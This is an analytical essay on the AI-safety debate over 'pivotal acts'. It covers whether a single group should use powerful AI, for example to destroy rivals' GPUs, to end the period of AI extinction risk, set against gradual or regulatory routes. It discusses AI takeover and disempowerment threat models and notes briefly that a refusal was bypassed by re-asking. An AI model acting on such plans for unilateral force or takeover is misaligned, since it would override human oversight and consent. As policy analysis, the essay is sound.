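# Must something decisively end the acute risk period of advanced AI? The reply to critics of pivotal acts

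## The dispute over pivotal acts and the terms it uses

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that transforms humanity's situation by greatly improving its long-run prospects. Most people who argue about pivotal acts mean a narrower case, in which the first group to build a powerful and safe AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has been debated largely on online forums such as LessWrong. Critics think the idea gives one group a licence to seize power over the rest of the world. Defenders answer that the critics also need something decisive to happen, but call it by a gentler name.

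Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AGI good enough to do AI research could lead quickly to superintelligence. This is one of the worries behind *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. The larger worry is that AI systems will become capable of permanently disempowering humanity. Humanity might then die out because an AI acts to stop people from building competitors to it, or as a side effect of an AI pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

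Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. On the usual account, a misaligned AGI is dangerous because power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal has reason to gather them. An aligned AGI does what its owners want, which creates a different danger. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) points out that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI may hold far more power than technology gives anyone today. A group that solved alignment first might therefore be able to stop a dangerous AI elsewhere, but it could also use the same power against everyone else.

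The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. (LessWrong's entry *Acute Risk Period* uses a broader definition that includes nuclear war and counts humanity as safe once it has spread across the stars.) The phrase was already central to the strategy that MIRI (2017) set out in a fundraising post. MIRI argued that nobody can yet say with confidence what a good long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period to work it out without hurry, which can begin only after the acute risk period ends. MIRI expected that some project would need a new technology to end it, most likely one developed with the help of a limited, aligned AGI. It argued that this AGI should have only the capabilities the job requires, since each extra capability makes alignment harder.

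That plan left fairly open who would build the AGI, which could be a small startup or a large multinational collaboration. MIRI also acknowledged other, less likely paths to a good outcome, and has since moved towards one of them. MIRI (2024) expected to prioritise policy and communications over research, with an international agreement among the major governments as a goal.

### Two senses of "pivotal"

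Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". For some years "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. For example, a researcher who wants a grant for AI safety work might have a manageable paper in mind about driverless trucks and unemployment. The researcher could call it relevant because unemployment could slow growth, slow growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an arms race in AI. The paper may be slightly relevant, but it is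 one small input among thousands, and the definition is meant to exclude such things.

Arbital's illustration is a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because it would leave the game largely unchanged. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, nor would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

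Arbital's definition of a pivotal act covers a wider range of acts than the later dispute suggests. Its candidates include making humans much more intelligent and building an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising at all. The most detailed example is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them about 27 years of work in a day. This counts as pivotal because it replaces a rushed race with nearly unlimited time, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment and no other laboratory has been shut down. The definition does not require force or secrecy, or that a single group carry out the act. Arbital's borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, so a collective achievement can at least come close to qualifying.

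According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people probably picked it up from context without reading the definition. Many of them understood it in a narrower sense, as one group's use of AI to stop all dangerous AI projects. Otto Barten uses it this way in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, where the pivotal act is whatever the first aligned AI does to make sure that nobody ever builds an unaligned one. The LessWrong post also criticizes a looser use, in which people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by some years. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan that turns the extra years into lasting safety.

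The difference between the senses matters because the narrow one includes the actor and the method in its definition. Anyone who uses the narrow sense to ask "does the world need a pivotal act?" is also asking, often without noticing, whether one group should impose it.

### The example of the chips

The best-known example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's AI chips. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI, uses "burn all GPUs" as its stock example. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. Without them, the leading group's competitors could not build their own AGI a few months later.

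Yudkowsky does not advocate this and has called it unrealistic. An AI that carried it out would have to find and destroy hardware all over the open world while sparing everything else, which he thinks would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to indicate roughly how much power an AI would need to keep somebody else from destroying the world in six months or three years, and calls it a "mild overestimate".

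Yudkowsky then tests proposals for making AI safe by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down every GPU on Earth. If a method works only on much weaker systems, the safe system it produces will not stop a careless competitor who is half a year behind. If the system is strong enough to do that, he thinks aligning it is no longer easy. He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would still prevent every other AGI from doing harm.

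Yudkowsky's disavowal covers burning chips, though, and not every act of comparable force. He writes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the range of politically acceptable ideas, and that he chose burning chips as his example so that he could truthfully deny advocating it when people objected. Readers therefore had some reason to suspect a real plan behind the toy example.

### Who should act

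The most influential criticism came two months before that list, and took aim at an argument that was going around in conversation. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, reports in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he had heard it from dozens of people in or near effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Some were joking, or half joking. At least a dozen were not. Critch did not take it for a majority view, and he noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share it. The argument has three steps:

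1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to keep running, one of those projects will probably develop an unsafe AGI in the end, and humanity will die out.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware, and should use them.

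Critch agrees with steps 1 and 2, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows" in step 2. Most of his case depends on this small change. In the original wording, the only party mentioned that might stop the other projects is the group with the AGI, so step 3 seems to follow. In Critch's wording, the premises show that somebody must stop the dangerous projects, but they don't specify who.

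Critch would rely on a broad set of outsiders. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to neutral, influential people who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants the technology sector to contribute advice and infrastructure rather than leave everything to governments, but he denies that one company has to do all the work or make all the judgment calls.

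Critch calls the argument fallacious, which seems a bit harsh. By his own account, people who meant it seriously would add that the laboratories should act by force "because otherwise it won't get done". With this missing premise, the argument is no longer a blunder, although the premise may be false and step 3 still has to assume that the attempt would do more good than harm. An early commenter on Critch's post made much the same point, writing that these people are far more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, and that to someone in that position "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". On this reading, the disagreement is mostly about how governments and international bodies would behave, which logic will not settle.

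Critch does not object to force as such, but he disagrees with the people he criticises about who should control it. He separates two ideas. Idea A is that humanity should develop a way of disabling AI hardware quickly in an emergency, for instance when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing one unsafely. Idea B is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build this capability. Critch accepts A and rejects B. He argues that having an AGI invade other people's property is risky in itself, because the system might be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understands, and he predicts that even the intention to do so would spread fear and racing among competitors. Accepting idea A is still a large concession, because it allows for shutting down a project against the wishes of the country that runs it.

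### The reply and its three claims

Defenders of pivotal acts start from the part of the argument that Critch accepts. They say that while many actors are approaching dangerous AI, the world becomes safe only when something decisive changes that situation. One commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argues that many helpful measures together may never end the acute risk period. Defenders add that a treaty or network of institutions strong enough to end it would itself be a decisive change, so critics who call for one are still calling for a pivotal act under another name.

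How much this establishes depends on what goes into the word "decisive". It can stand for any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Something must bring the risk from AI down and keep it down.
2. That something must be a distinct, identifiable event.
3. One actor must bring that event about unilaterally, that is, without the agreement of the others whom it affects.

A town that floods every spring needs some way to keep the river out. Ten years of building small drains and raising the banks might be enough, without any single decisive event. If only a dam will work, the townspeople can still vote to build it.

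Critch nearly grants the first claim when he agrees with step 2 of the argument, and he rejects the third when he rejects step 3. He barely addresses the second claim in his April post, though he later gave the name "pivotal process" to a change that many institutions bring about through many acts. Barten reaches a similar position from more pessimistic premises. He accepts that the world is safe only if nobody can ever build an unaligned powerful AI, observes that the laboratories do not appear to be planning a pivotal act, and concludes that the world will have to rely on global regulation of hardware and data.

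The conclusion that the world needs a pivotal act requires only the first two claims under Arbital's broad definition, but all three under the narrow one.

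## The argument that something must end the danger

In a 2022 online discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked critics of pivotal acts to consider what would happen after the first AGI. He wrote that as chips become more available and training methods more efficient, individual consumers should eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer, if nobody has destroyed the world by then. He asked how the critics expected people to prevent this, or how things could go well if people didn't.

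The question is awkward for anyone relying on a few responsible companies. Safety tests at the leading laboratories might make the next model safer, but they do nothing to stop a stranger from building a dangerous one on a home computer ten years later. The LessWrong complaint extends this doubt to AI safety plans in general: many helpful measures together may never end the acute risk period.

The argument behind both remarks has four premises:

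1. People can build an AI that would destroy or permanently disempower humanity.
2. The ability to build one spreads as computing gets cheaper and methods improve.
3. One careful project does not stop a careless one.
4. Nothing in the present situation halts the spread.

Therefore something must change the situation, or somebody will eventually build the dangerous AI.

The claim that someone will "eventually" make a fatal mistake depends on how many builders there are. If each has an independent 1% chance of making one, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten builders and over 99% with five hundred. Real builders copy each other's safety methods and errors, so their risks are not independent and the true figure could be a lot lower. But the total risk still rises unless the risk per builder shrinks about as fast as the number of builders grows.

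### Whether AI could be that dangerous

Somebody who rejects the first premise can accept all the others without concluding that something must end the danger. If no AI could ever destroy humanity, the spread of AI might still bring crime and unemployment, but there would be no acute risk period to end. Bensinger anticipated this objection and asked people who hold it to say so explicitly. They could believe that his scenario will never happen, however far technology advances, or that it is so improbable that they would rather focus on more likely futures.

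Doubters have different reasons. Barten, who has argued about this in public, finds that most people easily believe an AI might not share their interests but have more trouble believing that it will soon be powerful enough to take over the world. Another participant in the same discussion thought that doubt about misalignment was the bigger obstacle to strict regulation. One of Bensinger's critics suggested that intelligence alone may not be enough for a takeover, because an AI would also need resources or the cooperation of others, which governments and companies could deny it. This objection is strongest against the home-computer scenario, since a lone consumer's AI would start with very little. It is weaker if the AI belongs to a large company that has already put it in charge of factories or computer networks.

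A person who doubts AI's power can also reject pivotal acts and still accept the first premise. A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* called the idea of a pivotal act "borderline insanity", partly because it seems to need a nearly infallible superintelligence that may be impossible. But the same commenter feared that AI could remain "smart enough to kill us, not smart enough to save us" for a long time, which would leave the danger in place with no pivotal act available to end it.

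Nobody has built an AI that can destroy humanity, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. Some of the most concrete evidence comes from hacking. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a test from October 2026 in which a freely downloadable model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks can do real harm but are far from ending humanity, and people who accept the first premise and people who reject it will disagree about whether more progress of the same kind would produce an AI that could.

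In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, one comment takes a middle position, describing AI with dangerous capabilities as a low-probability but high-impact risk. A reader who agrees can still use the argument, but only to conclude that ending the danger is worth some sacrifice, and how much depends on the probability. This position fits the advice in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments seeing no case for restraining AI today should still preserve their ability to do so, for example by tracking where the chips are.

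### How far the ability has spread

The second premise has much better evidence, although "the ability to build one" covers several different things.

Training costs fall quickly for any fixed level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 tests to rate around 200 models on a single scale, and estimated that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same level. If that continued for four years, a capability that takes $1 billion of computing to train today would take less than $1 million worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead gives a range of two to six times a year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. Meanwhile, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the leaders stay ahead by spending more, even as others reach last year's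 level for less.

Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. But the cost of testing the newest models stayed flat or rose, because they are larger and reason at greater length.

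The clearest sign of spread is the performance of open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run them, while the weights of closed models are kept private. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its data also show that three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, each released a model in April 2026 that scored about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Moonshot had come within two points of GPT-5 in January with a model trained with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, though the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

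The gap has not closed since. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only public releases, and the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

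Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the larger figure probably better reflects general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that one of the open models AISI had tested was probably the best open-weight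 model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A lag of three to ten months is short enough to show that a handful of laboratories can't keep a capability to themselves for long. But most of these followers are companies with large budgets and many chips, so their progress doesn't show that a small group, let alone a hobbyist, could train the same model.

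Running a model that someone else trained is much easier than training one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, as Barnett notes, while a few GPUs are enough to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the best models from a year earlier or less. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that ordinary MacBooks can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. Bensinger asked about training at home, but the danger could arrive sooner if one large developer published a dangerous model or lost it to thieves, because people with modest hardware could then run it.

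It is very uncertain when someone could train a dangerous model at home. Suppose such a model needs 100,000 GPUs today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After about ten and a half years, one GPU could train it in the same time. At a sixfold rate this takes about six and a half years, and at sixtyfold less than three. A home graphics card is slower than the data-centre chips assumed here, but future cards will be faster, and a truly dangerous AI may need far more computing than today's best models. Small builders also may not benefit from progress at the full rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives extrapolated evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: a new design for language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If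 that pattern holds, the published rates apply mostly to big spenders, and Bensinger's "eventually" could be decades away.

Whether followers ever catch up depends partly on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader who spends ever more on training with a follower on a fixed budget, who still benefits from better chips and methods. Let P(C) be the performance that a developer gets from effective computing C. Both start from C₀, and after t years the leader has bᵗC₀ and the follower aᵗC₀, where b > a > 1. The follower catches up in the long run if

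P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

The follower catches up on every measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, because both developers approach the same ceiling. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the longest task an AI can finish, the follower catches up only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. On most such measures, the leader stays ahead forever.

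The home-computer question is about a threshold, which behaves like a measure with a ceiling. Once an AI can destroy the world, it matters little that someone else's AI is a hundred times better, unless the better one can stop it. The second premise therefore looks sound for dangers that require only a fixed level of ability, but much weaker for dangers that come from being stronger than everyone else. We can't get a date from the mathematics in either case.

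### Careful builders and careless ones

Barten's 2023 post mostly defends the third premise. He argues that a safe AI does not reduce the risk of extinction merely by being safe, because every other builder can still make a dangerous one. He borrows Yudkowsky's joke that if all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, you could try a sponge.

Open-weight models show the same problem on a small scale. A company that keeps its model private can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Those precautions don't constrain another company that publishes its weights. AISI points out that publication is permanent, since people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. AISI's testers found few safeguards in the open models they examined. One model occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied when they asked again a few times.

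Careful projects can have influence by publishing safety methods that others adopt or by convincing governments that the danger is real, and the premise can mislead if it suggests otherwise. But in those cases the protection depends on other people's choices. A safe AI that only answers questions does not change what the careless project does.

Barten sees three ways out:

- The builders of an aligned AI use it for a pivotal act.
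- Governments regulate hardware or data and keep doing so for as long as necessary, so that nobody gets access to dangerous AI.
- Defence beats offence, meaning that aligned superintelligences can protect humanity indefinitely from unaligned ones.

The first two would stop the spread. The third would let it continue but make it survivable, which amounts to denying the third premise. Barten says most people consider this unrealistic, but a commenter replied that aligned AI with a head start could block whatever came later.

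Barten admits that his list may be incomplete and that its entries overlap. For example, a pivotal act by a government could count as an extreme (and illegal) form of regulation, and a government that used aligned AI to enforce a law would be doing something like a pivotal act. The list also omits at least one possibility, which is that safe methods become the cheapest and most effective way to build AI. Careless developers would then use them too, and the spread of the technology would matter less.

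He expects offence to beat defence, and he thinks the world is more likely to agree on good enough regulation than somebody is to solve alignment in time and then carry out a successful pivotal act. If no one performs a pivotal act, he argues, governments will have to keep dangerous AI away from nearly everybody, even after somebody has solved alignment. Regulation that could do this could also keep dangerous AI away from the leading laboratories. He concludes, though many alignment researchers would resist this, that humanity could survive without solving alignment, provided that the controls last.

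### What slows the spread now

The fourth premise is overstated if it means that nothing stands in the way. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett argues that this concentration makes chips much easier to track, and urges governments to preserve it. Export controls also make chips somewhat harder to get, although smugglers get around them.

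None of these obstacles stops the cost of a given capability from falling, and some are weakening. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and companies keep publishing ways to spread a training run over many separate sites. Official oversight also has gaps. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described a voluntary White House scheme that reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly leaves out open ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert predicts that under business as usual, more capable and more widely available models will outpace both testing and regulation.

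Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Four are reversible, such as states refusing inspections, and six would be difficult to undo. The other five, including the discovery of more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to undo. Even an unreleased dangerous model would be a problem, because a government that deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

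A critic could answer that regulation is developing too, and that the premise describes only the rules of 2026. That is fair, but it doesn't affect the conclusion, because new rules that stop the spread would count as the "something" that ends the danger. The conclusion allows so many candidates that it is close to the truism that a danger lasts until something ends it. Its force comes from the fourth premise, that the things now slowing the spread will not be enough.

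### From "something must" to "someone must"

If the four premises are true, they support the first claim, that something must bring the risk down and keep it down. They leave the second and third claims open.

The second claim is easy to assume because "something" sounds like a single thing. Ten modest changes that together ended the danger would satisfy the conclusion as well as one dramatic change. A defender on LessWrong argued that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions or events, but that is a further premise, which the falling cost of computing does not establish.

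The third claim comes from the inference that if something must change, then presumably someone must change it. This is fine as long as "someone" can mean two hundred governments acting together, but not once the word comes to mean one party acting without the others.

This happened in the discussion where Bensinger asked his question. One commenter listed three ways to stop AGI from spreading. People could use existing technology, for example to enforce a lasting global ban on GPUs outside a single joint project, with monitoring everywhere; an early AGI; or some other new technology, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). The commenter then called the first option impossible. That removed the only option that relies on governments from the start, so the job begins to look like one for an exceptionally capable laboratory.

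Bensinger himself doubted governments because he thought they would have too little time. He expected only a year, or perhaps five, between the first AI that matches the best human scientists and the point where humans can no longer keep up, while most hopes for governance seemed to him to need about fifty years. He may be right, but this judgment about how fast AI and institutions move needs its own evidence. It also doesn't establish the third claim, since several governments could build the early AGI together and agree beforehand on its use.

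One critic accepted that individuals may someday be able to train or run very dangerous AI, but drew the opposite lesson. Major states will get there first, then smaller states and large companies, and individuals last, which suggests introducing controls in the same order: an agreement between the major states, then measures to stop others from acquiring the technology, and finally laws and surveillance for companies and individuals. Barnett, who works at MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act came from, also worries that dangerous AI will become too easy to build. Barnett's plan is for the United States and China to reach an agreement, bring in their allies and inspect each other's data centres. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if they saw inspections as necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe.

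## Whether the danger could fade without a decisive event

Ten modest changes could end the danger as completely as one dramatic change if together they reduce the yearly risk fast enough. The speed required is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through the first n years is

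S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) … (1 − hₙ).

If the yearly hazard h never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time, because each year multiplies it by 1 − h, which stays at least a fixed distance below 1. If the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum, and no single year brings certain catastrophe, the chance of survival levels off above zero. For small hazards, 1 − h is close to e⁻ʰ, so the chance of survival is roughly e to the power of minus the total hazard.

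Consider three possible futures:

- The hazard is 2% a year for a century. Humanity has about a 13% chance of surviving the century, and the chance keeps shrinking if the hazard persists.
- The hazard is 10% a year for five years, and then something reduces it to almost nothing. The chance of survival is about 59%.
- The hazard is 10% in the first year and falls by a fifth every year, to 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. The chance of survival is about 60%, however long one waits.

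The last two futures are almost equally safe, but only one contains an event that ends the danger. In the other, the danger fades too gradually to identify a year in which humanity became safe.

The match is not a coincidence. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, studied what it takes for anything, from a computer file to a civilization, to last forever. He measures a declining risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial level that would be as dangerous as the whole endless future. If the risk each year is a fraction b of the year before, that number is 1/(1 − b). A decline of a fifth makes b equal to 0.8, which gives five years. (Eubanks applies b to the logarithm of the survival chance and not to the hazard itself, hence the small difference between 59% and 60%.)

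Even if the yearly hazard falls towards zero, humanity may not have a good chance of surviving in the long run. Suppose the hazard is 1/10 in the first year, 1/11 in the next, then 1/12, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then 9/(n + 9), which is about 8% after a century and under 1% after a millennium. A somewhat faster decline can be enough. If the hazard in year n is 10% divided by n², humanity has about an 84% chance of surviving forever.

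The starting level matters as much as the speed. This table gives the chance of never suffering the catastrophe:

| Hazard in the first year | Halves every year | Falls by a fifth every year | Falls by a tenth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 0.3% |

The mathematics supports the claim that something must bring the risk down and keep it down, but not the claim that this must be a distinct event. A sudden drop in risk and a gradual decline leave about the same chance of survival if the total hazard is the same.

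### What would make the risk fall

The philosopher Toby Ord uses similar arithmetic in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. He calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages. Ord points out that at a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

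Ord thinks a continued decline in risk may be easier than it sounds. A good institution or a better understanding of the dangers lowers the risk in many later centuries, so people don't have to keep working harder to make it fall. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. The post adds that a constant risk can be tolerable if it is small enough for the time available. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1%. The chance of survival tends to zero only over endless time, which nobody needs to plan for.

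The risk from AI could well rise by default, since the ability to build dangerous systems is spreading. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models survival with two quantities: the number of actors who can end civilization, and the chance that any one of them does. Suppose that with a fixed number of actors, civilization has an even chance of lasting 600 years. If the number grows by 1% a year, the 600 years shrink to about 190. The number of AI builders could grow much faster. If it doubled every year, the risk per builder would have to fall by 60% a year for the total risk to fall by a fifth.

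Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general reason to expect the hazard to stay high. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, but perhaps the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

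- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His hypothesis also covers smaller catastrophes than the acute risk period does, since "devastation" includes the death of 15% of the world's population.

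In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes the harm reasonably cheap to prevent, or when people lose the ability to cause it. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable for as long as it remains in the default condition. During that time the hazard rate stays above some positive minimum, so if the condition never ends, the probability of survival approaches zero.

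Bostrom also argues against relying on partial measures. If ordinary people could use some technology for mass killing, he estimates that halving the number who would want to might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person to cause devastation or a million, and he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. The range spans six powers of ten, and halving the number of people covers only 0.3 of one, or 5% of the range. Ten successive halvings would cover about half the range, so small measures of this kind can add up, but slowly.

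Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He acknowledges that such powers could do serious harm, but mostly sets that issue aside. He doesn't think the change has to be sudden. A state might launch a crash programme of surveillance after a frightening disaster, or a society might drift towards total surveillance over decades because cameras keep getting cheaper and people find them convenient. Defenders of pivotal acts can cite Bostrom for the claim that ending the danger requires extraordinary powers, but his gradual route is a problem for their claim that it requires a decisive event.

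### Thorstad's doubts about lasting safety

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that lasting safety will follow a dangerous period. *High risk, low reward*, his paper on the value of reducing existential risk, starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century. In this model, getting through the present century matters less than it would if later centuries were safer.

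People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable therefore need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. To show why the fall must come soon, he imagines a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Over a weekend, survival is likely and well worth fighting for, but over a year the person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does. In his model with a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, but only a tenth of one century if the perils last fifty.

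Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop inadequate. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will be even more powerful, so their own reasoning suggests the risk could rise. Greater wisdom might help, but he doubts it would help enough. For example, several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting humanity would multiply the population such a country looks after by at most twenty, much less than the pessimists need. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

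Thorstad takes the argument from economic growth more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model in which people grow richer, care less about further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that this model ties the risk to consumption, when the main dangers come from technology, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The favourable result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, while each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

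*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) has since developed the case for growth. It argues that once a risky technology exists, standing still is also risky. Faster development can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by increasing the willingness to pay for safety, so the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. The danger could then fade with no single turning point. But the argument assumes that a single "planner" decides how much to pay, weighing safety against consumption for everybody. The world Bostrom describes has no such planner, which is a large part of what makes it dangerous. The growth argument therefore shows that the best policy can lead to a gradual decline in risk, but it doesn't show that competing countries and companies would choose that policy.

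In a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a shorter version of Thorstad's argument, one commenter objected that engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and computers by larger factors than the one he finds surprising. Another argued that past risk must have been low for humanity to have lasted this long, so it is no more natural to assume a permanent jump to high risk than a temporary one. But as a third participant answered, risk could also oscillate or wander, and a guess about its future path is worth little without a close look at the technology.

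According to a defence of Thorstad in the same discussion, a real chance of permanent survival requires, in most models, a risk that declines at least exponentially and at a fast rate. The n² example shows that exponential decline isn't strictly necessary, but the requirement that risk fall quickly is harder to avoid.

One can also be unsure which model is right. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. For example, someone who gives 90% to a permanent hazard of 2% a year, and 10% to a hazard that starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, should expect about a 6% chance of permanent survival. That is bleak but not zero, and raising it means making the second path more likely.

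The part of Thorstad's paper most relevant to the dispute over pivotal acts is a footnote in which he sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Defenders of pivotal acts have something close to this in mind. His paper helps their case by weakening the hope that the danger will fade by itself, but it doesn't test their solution. His general doubt applies to that solution too, because a group that stopped every dangerous project in one year would still need an arrangement that could withstand the next century's technology.

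### Smooth paths and sharp turns

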